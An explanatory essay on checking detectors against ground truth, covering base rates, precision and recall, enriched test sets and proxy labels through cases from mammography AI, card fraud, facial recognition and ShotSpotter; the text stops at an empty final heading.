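# Checking AI Detections Against What Really Happened, and the Limits of Human Review

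## What it means to check a detection against the truth

Many organisations use software to search a large number of cases for the few that matter. Banks use it to find fraud in card payments, screening programmes to find cancer in mammograms, audit firms to find errors and manipulation in accounting entries, and AI developers to find misbehaviour in the records of their own software agents. This kind of software is called a *detector*. It sorts cases into suspicious and not suspicious, and marks each suspicious one with a *flag*. A flag is only a reason to investigate, and many flags turn out to be wrong.

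Checking a detector means comparing its flags with what really happened. This can be simple for a single case, such as whether a cardholder made a particular payment. It is much harder with a million cases, because someone has to find out what happened in each one, and people never learn the truth about most of them.

### One case, from score to outcome

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women through the German breast screening programme. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist read the images with AI support.

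The software gives each examination a score between 0 and 1, with 1 the most suspicious. The developers used older screening data to choose a threshold that about 1.5% of examinations would exceed, and those examinations get a flag. The radiologist first reads the images without seeing the flag. If the radiologist calls a flagged examination unsuspicious, an alert appears and points to a region of the image, and the radiologist accepts or rejects it. An accepted alert sends the examination to a conference of at least three radiologists. If they find it suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for more imaging and sometimes for a biopsy. A pathologist examines the tissue removed in the biopsy, and the pathologist's report is the outcome.

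Among the 260,739 women, the software flagged 3,959 examinations. Radiologists saw an alert for 2,233 of them and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 diagnoses of cancer. Those diagnoses amount to about 5% of the flags, but the share of flags that were right is presumably higher, because the flags that set off no alert include examinations the radiologist had already called suspicious, and some of those women presumably had cancer too. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected were right. Eisemann and colleagues leave that to a follow-up after two to three years, by which time any tumour present at screening may have become apparent.

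Card fraud detection follows the same steps at a different speed. According to the online Fraud Detection Handbook, a payment usually gets its risk score in less than a second, while confirming a fraud with the client can take days or weeks. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes how an investigator phones the cardholder, records the payment as genuine or fraudulent, and blocks the card if it was fraud. Investigators can check only a few alerts a day, so the alerts are the day's riskiest payments, up to the number staff can handle, rather than every payment above a fixed score.

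Auditors also have time to review only some of the entries, which limits what any detector can achieve. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026) shows that if a ledger holds 336 anomalies of one type and the auditor can read only 100 entries, the auditor can catch at most 30% of those anomalies, however good the detector's scores are.

### Truth and agreement

*Ground truth* is what is actually the case, regardless of the detector's output. Researchers in remote sensing have used the term since the 1960s to mean measurements made at ground level, as opposed to interpretations of images taken from a distance, according to *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026). Machine learning has since given it a narrower meaning. The international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines it as the value of the target for a labelled item of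 data, and notes that this value need not match the real world.

The narrower meaning can mislead a buyer, because developers measure accuracy against their own labels. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes how researchers spent 11 months watching managers at a large health care organisation pilot five AI tools. All five came with impressive performance figures, but several did extremely poorly.

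A *reference standard* is the best available procedure for establishing the truth of a case, though it can be wrong. The term comes from medicine, and the US FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) uses it in nearly this sense. A reference standard may be a single test, a combination of methods, or a period of watching the patient. In the screening example, the tumour is the ground truth and the biopsy is the reference standard.

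Högberg and colleagues would object to the idea of a truth independent of anyone's procedure. They argue that people construct every ground truth through a series of choices. In one of their examples, investigators trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types and got 74% accuracy. They then merged the types into five, trained a new model, and got 92%. Which set of types is right depends on what the map is for. The argument holds for categories, because somebody has to decide what counts as fraud before any payment can be fraudulent. But once fraud is defined, whether the cardholder made the payment doesn't depend on what a dataset records, and a detector can be wrong about it.

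Checking whether the detector agrees with a person is different from checking whether it is right. The FDA warns that two tests can agree and both be wrong. When a study compares a new test with anything other than a reference standard, the agency wants the result called "positive percent agreement" instead of "sensitivity", even though the calculation is the same.

A correct detection can be scored as wrong because the human labels are wrong. *Human-Curated Validation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Health Data* (Boman, 2023) describes a pilot of software for finding metastases in the adrenal glands on CT scans. The researchers scored it by how far the areas it marked overlapped with those radiologists had marked, with 1 being a perfect match. The median was 0.89, but several scans scored zero. When another radiologist reviewed these, the main cause turned out to be a bug in the radiologists'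 marking tool, which mixed up the left and right glands. On some scans the algorithm had been more accurate than the radiologists' markings. The score measured how closely the software matched human markings, which Boman points out is different from how well it does its job.

Reviewers can also agree with little effort when they can see the machine's answer. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), a study of detectors that label the behaviour of AI agents, one author reviewed 90 records of agents at work with the automatic labels in view. For 67 of the 90, they confirmed all the labels in a single step.

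Reviewers who agree with each other are more reassuring, but they may share a mistake. In *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), on detectors of computer intrusions, two language models rated 39 cases and agreed on 38, but the paper does not claim to have established that the labels are true. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), two people judged 120 replies by AI agents and agreed on 114. Of the 60 replies that an automatic pipeline had labelled "ungrounded" (roughly, lacking support in the evidence), one reviewer upheld 32 and the other 30. The pipeline probably flags too many replies, but the paper treats the human verdicts as corroboration rather than ground truth, which seems appropriately cautious.

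### Four kinds of truth

How firmly anyone can check a detector depends on how the truth about its cases comes out.

Some detections have a direct test that settles whether they are correct, such as a biopsy for a suspected tumour. A phone call to a cardholder about a suspected fraud is almost as conclusive, since the cardholder normally knows whether the payment was theirs.

Other cases can be checked only after a later event. A cardholder who got no call may notice a strange charge on the statement and dispute it. A cancer that nobody saw on the mammogram may be diagnosed before the next screening round. This can take weeks or years, and someone has to notice the event and connect it with the original case.

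In other cases, the truth is a decision that a court or a trained person makes by applying a definition. No instrument can measure whether an image is illegal or whether a set of accounts is legally fraudulent. Similarly, doctors diagnose lupus using published guidelines, and where no standard exists, the FDA lets an expert panel write one, provided the panel works independently of the new test's results.

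In many cases, nobody ever establishes the truth. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain that a payment counts as genuine by default if no one disputes it within a set period, although some of these payments are frauds that both the system and the cardholder missed. The default can also be the harmful category. Högberg and colleagues describe a widely used mushroom dataset whose makers classed mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous, and no record survives of which ones these were. In both examples, unknown cases received a definite label, and the data no longer show which cases were unknown.

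Checking one detector may involve several of these methods, and which one applies to a case often depends on whether the detector flagged it. For example, the bank phones the cardholder about a flagged payment, but an unflagged payment isn't checked until the cardholder reads the statement.

### A million cases

Suppose a detector goes through 1,000,000 cases, of which 1,000 are *real cases*, meaning that they are what the detector looks for. It flags 90% of the real cases and 1% of the rest. Because the example is invented, we know the truth about every case, which we almost never do in practice, and we can fill in every box of the table.

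| | Real | Not real | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Flagged** | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| **Not flagged** | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The *base rate*, or prevalence, is the share of all cases that are real. In this example it is 1,000 out of 1,000,000, or 0.1%, which is low but realistic. Frauds made up about 0.2% of the payments that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues analysed, and the German programme found cancer in about 0.6% of the women it screened.

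*Recall*, which medicine calls sensitivity, is the share of real cases that the detector flags. Here it is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%, and the other 100 are *missed cases*. The *false positive rate* is the share of non-cases that the detector flags, which is 9,990 out of 999,000, or 1%. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real, which is 900 out of 10,890, or 8.3%.

The detector has a false positive rate of 1%, yet nearly 92% of its flags are wrong. Both figures count the same 9,990 errors, but the first divides them by all the cases that are not real and the second by all the flags. Real cases are so rare here that false flags on 1% of the ordinary cases far outnumber the correct flags. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because a detector that never flagged anything would sort 99.9% of the cases correctly, compared with 98.99% for this one.

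### Why recall is harder to check than precision

Calculating precision requires only the top row of the table. An organisation with enough staff could investigate all 10,890 flagged cases, and one with fewer could investigate several hundred at random and get a fair estimate. Calculating recall also requires the 100 missed cases, which are among the 989,110 that the detector did not flag, about one in every 9,900. A reviewer who opened 1,000 of these unflagged cases at random would find no real case nine times in ten.

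The number of missed cases can also look harmless. A hundred missed cases in a million items is only 0.01% of the total, but it is a tenth of the cases the detector was meant to find. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) describes a version of this problem. If 1% of items are relevant, and an audit proves that the missed ones make up at most 0.5% of all items, then recall is only guaranteed to be at least 50%. At the running example's base rate of 0.1%, proof that missed cases make up at most 0.1% of all items would be useless, because a detector that caught no real cases would also pass.

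*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) describes a detector that looks excellent if only its flags are checked. A language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. In the tenth of the postings where remote work was most common, it flagged 710, and 660 of those were remote according to the employer's own entry, a precision of 93%. But it missed 743 of the 1,403 remote postings in that group, and 55% of the remote postings in the whole set. The model tended to catch short postings that announced remote work at the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once further down. Long postings tend to be for better-paid jobs, so a researcher who checked only the flagged postings would have approved the label and then underestimated the pay gap between remote and other jobs by nearly 40%.

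In cancer screening, doctors find some of the cancers that were missed. Radiologists in the German study still read the examinations that the software had tagged as normal, and they found 20 cancers among them. Other cancers, called interval cancers, are found between one screening and the next. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the newer version of a commercial model gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, but to only 44.5% of the interval cancers. Anyone who calculated the model's recall on the day of screening, from the cancers known by then, would have got 93.5% and had no way of knowing the figure for interval cancers.

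## Why most flags are false when real cases are rare

In the running example, the detector wrongly flags only 1% of ordinary cases, yet about 11 of every 12 flags are wrong. Anyone can calculate a detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, from three numbers: how common real cases are, the share of real cases it flags, and the share of ordinary cases it wrongly flags.

Call the recall *r*, the false positive rate *f* and the base rate *b*. Out of N cases, bN are real, and the detector flags a share r of them, which makes rbN correct flags. The other (1 − b)N cases are not real, and the detector flags a share f of those, which makes f(1 − b)N false flags. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives the precision, and N cancels out because it appears in every term:

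precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

This is a form of Bayes' rule, which converts the chance that a real case is flagged into the chance that a flagged case is real. In the example, rb is 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009 and f(1 − b) is 0.01 × 0.999 = 0.00999, so precision is 0.0009 / 0.01089, or 8.3%.

The ratio of correct flags to false ones is often easier to work with. It equals (r / f) × (b / (1 − b)). Here r / f is 90, so a flag multiplies the odds that a case is real by 90. That is strong evidence, but the odds were only 1 to 999 before the flag, so they rise to 90 to 999, or about one correct flag for every 11 false ones.

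For half the flags to be real, the developers would have to cut the false flags from 9,990 to 900, which means a false positive rate of about one in 1,110. For nine in ten to be real, the rate would have to be about one in 10,000. Better recall alone would not be enough, because even a detector that caught all 1,000 real cases would have a precision of only 9.1% if it still raised 9,990 false flags. As a rough rule, most flags can be real only if the false positive rate is lower than the base rate.

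The base rate can also change while the detector stays the same. If next month's million cases include only 100 real ones, the detector will make 90 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, and its precision will fall to 0.9%. Staff who investigate the flags might well conclude that the detector had got worse.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Computer security researchers met this problem early. An intrusion detector searches records of activity on a computer system for signs of a break-in, and nearly all of that activity is innocent. Axelsson (2000) argued in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate limits such a system more than its ability to recognise attacks does.

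The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to ignore how common something is when judging evidence for it. Axelsson gives the example of a 99% accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease. By the formula above, the test's false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01% for half the positive results to be correct.

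The argument shows how low an intrusion detector's false positive rate has to be, but not that such a rate is out of reach. Whether a detector achieves it has to be measured. More than twenty years later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, still described relatively high numbers of false positives among detectors that don't rely on known attack signatures. Erbacher wants researchers to analyse false positives as deeply as they analyse correct detections. That seems sensible if Axelsson is right about the limiting factor, since a single harmless program that sets off the same alarm every night can account for many false flags.

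### Test sets with too many real cases

Developers often test a detector on an *enriched* test set, in which real cases are far more common than in practice. Suppose the running example's detector checks 10,000 test cases, half of them real. It flags 4,500 of the 5,000 real cases and 50 of the others, so its precision is 98.9% on the test set, compared with 8.3% in use.

Enriching a test set makes sense because real cases are hard to collect at their natural rate. At the running example's base rate, a developer who wanted 1,000 real cases to test on would have to find out what really happened in a million cases. Smaller sets with a natural mix contain very few real cases to learn from. *Automating the Expert Eye* (2026) tested a detector on 970 recordings from force spectroscopy, a technique that measures the forces on molecules as an instrument pulls them. Only 13 recordings showed the rare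 event the researchers were looking for. The detector found 12 of them, a recall of 92%, but one more miss would have lowered the recall to 85%.

Recall and the false positive rate can carry over from an enriched test set to real use if the cases are of the same kind, because recall is measured only on real cases and the false positive rate only on ordinary ones. Precision depends on how many of each the developer included. A buyer who knows the mix can correct for it. A precision of 98.9% means 90 correct flags for each false one. The test set had one real case for each ordinary one, and the real world has one for every 999, so the buyer divides 90 by 999 and gets about one correct flag for every 11 false ones.

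A recent competition measured this drop on medical images. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports on 11 teams' software for detecting early neoplasia (abnormal growth that is cancer or may become it) in patients with Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer. The organisers compared the systems' precision at the threshold where each caught 90% of the images with neoplasia.

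The test set held 3,232 images with neoplasia and 23,176 without, so about 12% were real cases. The best system had a precision of 32%. The organisers then kept all the normal images and randomly sampled the images with neoplasia to get one for every 100 normal images, which is roughly the ratio they expect in routine check-ups. They repeated this 1,000 times, and the best system's median precision fell to 3.5%, or about one correct flag in 29. A precision of 32% on the full set implies that the software flagged about 27% of the normal images. With one real case per 100 normal images, the formula then gives a similar precision of 3.3%.

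The same system had an AUROC of 0.92. This widely used score is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen real case above a randomly chosen ordinary one. A score of 0.92 is excellent for ranking, but AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so staff can't tell from it how many false flags they will face.

### Accuracy and the choice of threshold

Accuracy is no better. RARE26's *Task & Evaluation*, the rules for the next edition of the competition, rejects it because a detector that flagged nothing would score about 99%. Some researchers instead use *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of real cases and the share of ordinary cases that the detector gets right. The detector in the running example gets 90% and 99%, so its balanced accuracy is 94.5%. Jaspers and colleagues warn that balanced accuracy can also overstate a detector's usefulness, and this example suggests they are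 right, since 92% of the detector's flags are false.

Precision also depends on where the developers set the threshold. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also flags more ordinary ones. The table shows what might happen if the developers in the running example moved their detector's threshold. The middle row shows the detector as described so far, and the other two rows are invented for comparison.

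| Threshold | Real cases flagged | Missed cases | False flags | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Low** | 980 | 20 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| **Middle** | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| **High** | 600 | 400 | 500 | 55% |

The high threshold has by far the best precision, but it misses 400 of the 1,000 real cases. The best threshold depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a wasted investigation. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches 300 more real cases but adds 9,490 false flags, about 32 for each extra case caught. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches another 80 but adds about 500 false flags for each. So if missing a case is as bad as 100 wasted investigations, the middle threshold is the best of the three. If it is as bad as 1,000, the low threshold is best, even though 98% of its flags are wrong.

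Real detectors can face an even steeper trade-off. One team in the Barrett's competition, from the University of York, tested its software on a fifth of the training images. Its figures imply that 32 of these images had neoplasia and 587 did not. At first the software caught 21 of the 32 and raised six false flags, for an accuracy of 97.25%, compared with 94.8% for flagging nothing. When the team lowered the threshold to catch 90% of the neoplasia, precision dropped from 78% to 8.9%. The software then caught about eight more images with neoplasia but raised around 290 more false flags.

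A badly chosen threshold can also make a good detector look worse than a poor one, as *If you’re presenting a classifier that detects misalignment and providing metrics* points out for monitors of AI systems. This is a reason to report results at several thresholds, or at an agreed recall, as the Barrett's organisers did.

A detector with low precision can still be useful. In the force spectroscopy test, 77 of the 89 flags were false, a precision of 13.5%. But the researchers had 89 recordings to check instead of 970, and missed only one of the 13 they wanted. In the running example, a reviewer finds about one real case in every 12 flagged cases, compared with one in every 1,000 without the detector. Whether that is good enough depends on how much work it takes to check a flag and how a false flag affects the person flagged.

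### Advice from drug safety

*Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition* (Norén, Meldau and Ellenius, 2025) offers guidance for people who build or buy detectors of rare events, with examples from pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for side effects. The guidance covers defining the task, designing the test set, using statistics that take the base rate into account, checking that performance holds up under different conditions, and fitting the detector into people's work.

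They identify two problems with test sets. The first is an unrealistic balance between real and ordinary cases, which the buyer can correct with the arithmetic above. The second is a lack of difficult real cases, which no formula can correct. Suppose half the real cases in the running example are obvious and half are subtle, and the detector catches 99% of the obvious ones and 81% of the subtle ones. Its recall is 90%, but a developer who tested it only on obvious cases would report 99%. The Barrett's competition shows that this difference can matter in practice. Every team's software consistently caught advanced neoplasia, but most of it struggled with the faint early signs that the patients' check-ups are meant to find.

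For this reason, Norén and colleagues want evaluators to examine individual cases in a structured way as well as calculate statistics. In the Uppsala Monitoring Centre podcast interview *How to use artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance, part 2*, Norén recommends looking at examples of what the detector missed, what it flagged wrongly and what it got right. The correct results are included because the detector may be solving only the simple problems.

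The appraisal draws on three tools. The first finds reports of side effects that involve pregnancy. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Pregnancy algorithm* describes how the tool applies fixed rules to a report's coded fields. It first excludes reports that are unlikely to concern a pregnancy, then flags any remaining report that meets at least one inclusion criterion. It deliberately leaves out reports about breastfeeding and cases where the father took the medicine. An evaluator therefore has to settle the definition of "pregnancy-related" before counting errors, because those reports would count as missed cases in a test set with a broader definition.

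The second tool looks for duplicates, meaning separate reports about the same patient and event. Duplicates are extremely rare among all possible pairs of reports. A database of a million reports contains about 500 billion pairs, so even 50,000 duplicate pairs would be only one in 10 million. In *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports*, Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2025) measured precision on randomly chosen pairs instead of an enriched test set. They ran pairs through their new model and an older one until each had flagged 100 as duplicates, and a doctor then judged the flagged pairs without knowing which model had picked them. The new model had the higher precision. This procedure measures precision at the natural base rate but doesn't measure recall, which the researchers measured on separate sets of labelled pairs.

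The third tool removes people's names from the written part of a report. In a test on reports from Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which collects suspected side effects, 179 of about 263,600 words and initials were names. The tool flagged 155 of them, a recall of 87%, and wrongly flagged 127 of the rest. Its false positive rate was 0.05%, a twentieth of the rate in the running example, but only 55% of its flags were correct.

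For this task, 55% may be acceptable. A false flag usually deletes a harmless word, and fewer than 1% of the 5,042 reports lost any clinically relevant information. A missed name, however, can expose a patient. The tool left at least one name in 13 reports, or 0.3% of all reports but 18% of the 71 that contained names. On closer review, what remained could have identified someone directly in one report and indirectly in two. Norén and colleagues recommend setting targets that reflect such differences in harm between types of error.

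Norén advises buyers to run a pilot on their own data. An enriched test set is "no longer like reality", and Norén expects many organisations to be disappointed by tools that don't perform as promised.

### False alerts on London's streets

In live facial recognition, two accurate figures about the same errors can give very different impressions. London's Metropolitan Police use cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of about 17,000 people, according to The Straits Times' *On London’s streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*. When the software finds a likely match, it alerts nearby officers, who decide whether to stop the person.

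The force's latest annual report, covering September 2024 to September 2025, gives a false alert rate of 0.0003% from more than three million faces, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. That is ten false alerts, or about one for every 300,000 faces. This rate is practically the same as the false positive rate because almost nobody in the crowd is on the watchlist.

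The share of alerts that are false is different from the 0.0003% figure. *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the Metropolitan Police's announcement of the report, says the deployments led to 962 arrests. If each arrest followed a correct alert, there were at least 972 alerts, and at most about 1% of them were false. A share of 1% is still low, but it is about 3,000 times as large as 0.0003%.

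These figures also show that most flags can be correct even when targets are rare. The police made roughly one arrest for every 3,100 faces, so the people they wanted were rare. But false alerts were about a hundred times rarer than that, so most alerts were correct.

Other deployments had similar rates per face but very different results. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* covers fixed cameras in Croydon, an area police chose partly for its high crime rate. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* covers a trial by a separate force, the British Transport Police, at busy railway stations.

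| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | False alerts per face | Arrests | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **London, Sept 2024 to Sept 2025** | over 3,000,000 | 10 | 0.0003% | 962 | at most 1% |
| **Croydon, Oct 2025 to March 2026** | 470,000 | 1 | 0.0002% | 173 | at most 0.6% |
| **Railway stations, Feb to July 2026** | over 500,000 | 1 | 0.0002% | 0 | 100% |

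As in the first row, the share for Croydon assumes one correct alert per arrest. The system produced only one alert at the stations in six months, and it was wrong. One alert is far too few to establish the system's precision there, but a police force could truthfully report a false alert rate of 0.0002% for the trial.

Small numbers also make it hard to tell whether false alerts affect some ethnic groups more than others. Eight of the ten false alerts in the annual report involved people from Black ethnic backgrounds. The Metropolitan Police said that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If every passer-by was equally likely to set off a false alert and half of them were Black, at least eight of ten false alerts would involve Black people by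 chance about one time in 18. If a fifth of them were Black, this would happen about one time in 13,000.

The police and Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, also disagree about what makes an alert correct. The police count an alert as correct if the person really is the one on the watchlist, and by that definition about 99% or more of the alerts were correct. Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Some are on the list because of court-imposed restrictions, for example, and officers may question them briefly and let them go. If only people wanted for arrest count as real cases, fewer than half of the alerts were correct on Big Brother Watch's account. The police definition is the right one for judging the software's matching, but the narrower one is more useful for judging how often the system finds the wanted criminals that the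 police emphasise when they defend it.

The number of false alerts per face and the share of alerts that are false both leave out people on the watchlist who walked past without setting off an alert. Both figures would be the same even if the cameras had missed nine such people for every one they caught. Police can estimate how many they miss by putting volunteers on a watchlist and sending them through the crowd.

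## What stands in for the truth, and how it can be wrong

Evaluators can rarely observe directly whether a flag is correct, so most use a substitute, such as an expert's opinion, an arrest, an upheld complaint or a court ruling.

An arrest shows that an officer had grounds to suspect someone, but some people who are arrested are innocent, and police fail to catch many offenders. A complaint depends on somebody noticing the harm and reporting it, and investigators uphold it only if they find enough evidence. A court decides whether the evidence meets a standard of proof, so an acquittal doesn't establish innocence, and a case that settles produces no ruling. An expert's label is an opinion based on what the expert was able to see.

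A substitute can also measure something other than what the buyer wants. MIT Sloan Management Review gives the example of hiring software. Its developers often count a candidate as good if they passed every interview, but the employer wants people who will do the job well for years. Software that copied every decision the interviewers made, including their mistakes, would score perfectly against the interview results.

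These errors can make a detector's score too high or too low. In the running example, 900 of the 10,890 flags are real. Suppose 40% of the real ones lead to an upheld complaint and none of the false ones do. An evaluator who counts a flag as correct only if it led to an upheld complaint will find 360 correct flags and report a precision of 3.3% instead of 8.3%. An evaluator who counts every flag as correct until someone proves otherwise might report nearly 100%.

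### Five AI tools in a hospital

The MIT Sloan article's account of five disappointing AI tools draws on a longer field study, *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021). The study followed 23 managers in the radiology department of a large US hospital from January to November 2019. Most of the managers were practising radiologists who also helped decide which software to adopt. The researchers observed 31 meetings about AI tools and held 22 interviews.

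The managers piloted each tool on the hospital's own cases. Most of the published scores were AUROCs, and the brain tumour tool's scores measured how well its outlines matched the experts'.

| Tool | Developers' labels | Published score | Hospital's labels in the pilot |
|---|---|---:|---|
| **Brain tumour outlines** | Outlines by one of four experts, approved by a neuroradiologist | 0.79 to 0.91 | One senior neuroradiologist |
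| **Bone age from hand x-rays** | Average of three paediatric radiologists | 0.989 | Average of two paediatric radiologists |
| **Chest x-ray triage** | Diagnoses by four radiologists | 0.85 to 0.97 | Consensus of two chest radiologists |
| **Mammography** | Biopsy results within 120 days | 0.93 | Mostly one radiologist |
| **Breast ultrasound** | Pathology, or a physician's diagnosis after a year | 0.88 | Mostly one radiologist |

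All five tools did poorly. One manager called the brain tumour tool's outlines "atrocious" because they included part of the scalp and left out important parts of the tumour.

The pilots used different images and labels from the developers' tests. The brain tumour developers had used clean research scans, and the hospital's scans were messier. Bone age poses a more basic problem, because radiologists estimate it by comparing an x-ray of a child's hand with an atlas, and hospitals use different atlases and methods. A tool could match three radiologists in one hospital almost perfectly and still disagree with two in another, and little further testing could settle who was right. "I have no idea how good we are," one manager admitted of the experts, after wondering how much their readings varied.

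For the two breast cancer tools, the developers had better labels than the hospital, because they used pathology, which is stronger evidence than the one radiologist's reading the hospital relied on. Some of the tools' apparent errors in those pilots were probably the radiologist's. A manager said that in the mammography pilot both the model and the radiologist had often been wrong.

The accounts of the mammography tool also differ. The 2021 paper lists biopsy results as the tool's labels but quotes a manager's complaint that the readers had not seen patients' earlier images, which radiologists always consult in practice. The MIT Sloan article describes a breast cancer tool whose labels came from a panel looking at single mammograms. If this is the same tool, the panel may have been the readers the AI was compared with, not the source of its labels. In that case, the score of 0.93 rests on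 better evidence than the article suggests.

The hospital went further with the brain tumour, bone age and chest tools but left the two breast cancer tools, which had the best labels, in doubt. Breast cancer has an accepted standard of proof, but the pilots mostly hadn't used it, and the managers couldn't tell whether the tools would help. The managers thought the existing way of measuring brain tumours was so bad that almost anything would improve on it. The study is qualitative and covers one department, so it is better evidence of how a good score can mislead buyers than of how often this happens.

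### Did anyone fire a gun?

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that US police use to detect gunfire. Software filters out sounds that clearly aren't gunfire and works out the location. An employee of the manufacturer, SoundThinking, then listens to the recording and decides, usually within a minute, whether to alert the police. Evaluators have scored the system from 1.5% to more than 97%.

The highest accuracy figure comes from Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which SoundThinking commissioned. It puts the system's accuracy at 97.63% in 2022, when SoundThinking sent out 270,367 alerts, and says that clients reported 0.36% of alerts as having no gunfire. SoundThinking calls this a false positive rate, although it seems to be a share of alerts and not of harmless sounds. The figures depend on police departments telling SoundThinking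 about possible errors, and an alert that nobody reports counts as correct. When a department does report one, SoundThinking staff review the incident and decide whether it was a false alert, a missed shot, a wrong location or no error.

The auditors saw that this could inflate the score if some departments rarely reported errors. An earlier edition, Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), left out the tenth of clients that reported least, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. That check addresses clients who don't bother to report errors, but not errors that no client can recognise. Officers who arrive at an empty street usually can't tell whether a gunman has left or someone let off a firework, so they have no error to report.

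The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) found that police recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of the 50,176 alerts (9.1%) between January 2020 and May 2021. That is 10.9% of the 41,830 alerts for which police recorded an outcome. The deputy inspector general said the report was "not about technological accuracy", according to EFF (2021), a digital rights group that itself criticises the system. But many people read the report as a finding that the system was wrong nine times in ten.

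New York's records show why the two methods produce such different results. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in 2024, breaks down the 940 alerts that police answered in June 2023. Police confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 to be unfounded, for example because of firecrackers, and could not classify the other 771. The system's precision that month was therefore between 13%, if all 771 were false, and 95%, if all were real gunfire. The unfounded alerts alone made up 5% of the total, about 14 times the share of false alerts in the Edgeworth figures.

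New York's contract used yet another measure. It required the company to score at least 90% on this formula:

score = alerts sent / (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

A false alert counts as an alert sent, so it raises the score. In January 2022 the company sent 102 alerts in Manhattan and missed or dismissed 20 shootings that police knew about, scoring 84%. With 78 more alerts, all of them false, it would have scored 90% (180 out of 200) and met the target. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) says that the contract gave the company a significant incentive to over-report.

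The formula resembles recall, but it omits any shot that neither the microphones nor anyone else reported. Police learn of a shooting the microphones missed only from a 911 call, a patrol or some other source.

The lowest score comes from Fayetteville, North Carolina. In *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation*, Gettleman and Kendall (2025) tried three substitutes for the truth on the same 18 months of data. They first checked whether police had given the alert an incident number, meaning somebody wrote a report. They then looked for a matching entry in the city's data on crimes against persons. This test is strict because a shot that hits nobody may not produce an entry. Finally, they searched a log of police responses for any confirmation, such as a shell casing, a witness, an arrest or a report.

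| Evaluation | What makes an alert count as correct | Alerts that count as correct |
|---|---|---:|
| **Edgeworth, all clients, 2022** | No client reported an error that the company upheld | 97.6%* |
| **Chicago, 2020 to 2021** | Police recorded evidence of a gun crime | 9.1% |
| **New York, June 2023** | Police found evidence or a witness, or someone called 911 | 13% |
| **Fayetteville, alerts without a 911 call** | Any sign of confirmation in the log | 23.7% |
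| **The same** | An incident number | 17.8% |
| **The same** | A matching crime against a person | 1.5% |

*This figure also counts missed and wrongly located shots as errors.

The three Fayetteville figures rose to 67.2%, 49.1% and 13.2% when a resident had also called 911. Gettleman and Kendall conclude that they can't determine from their data how accurate the alerts are, because an unconfirmed alert may be a false alarm or a real shot that left no trace.

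Only 18.0% of the 911 calls about gunfire that came without an alert led to an incident number, almost the same as the 17.8% of alerts without a call. If every report without an incident number were wrong, residents and the microphones would both be wrong about 82% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because Fayetteville's police have detailed orders to search the scene after an alert and no equivalent orders for calls. Calls did better on the stricter test of a matching crime, at 5.8% against 1.5% for alerts.

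The evidence from other cities is similar. *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation*, by Cook and Soliman, reports that police received 1,447 notifications of gunfire during a pilot in Durham, North Carolina, and confirmed 282. The paper's percentages imply that police confirmed about 9% of the alerts that came without a call. Signal Cleveland reported that researchers in Cleveland who studied alerts from 2020 to 2025 found the technology largely accurate, even though most alerts led to no evidence, victims, suspects or witnesses.

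### The manufacturer's reply

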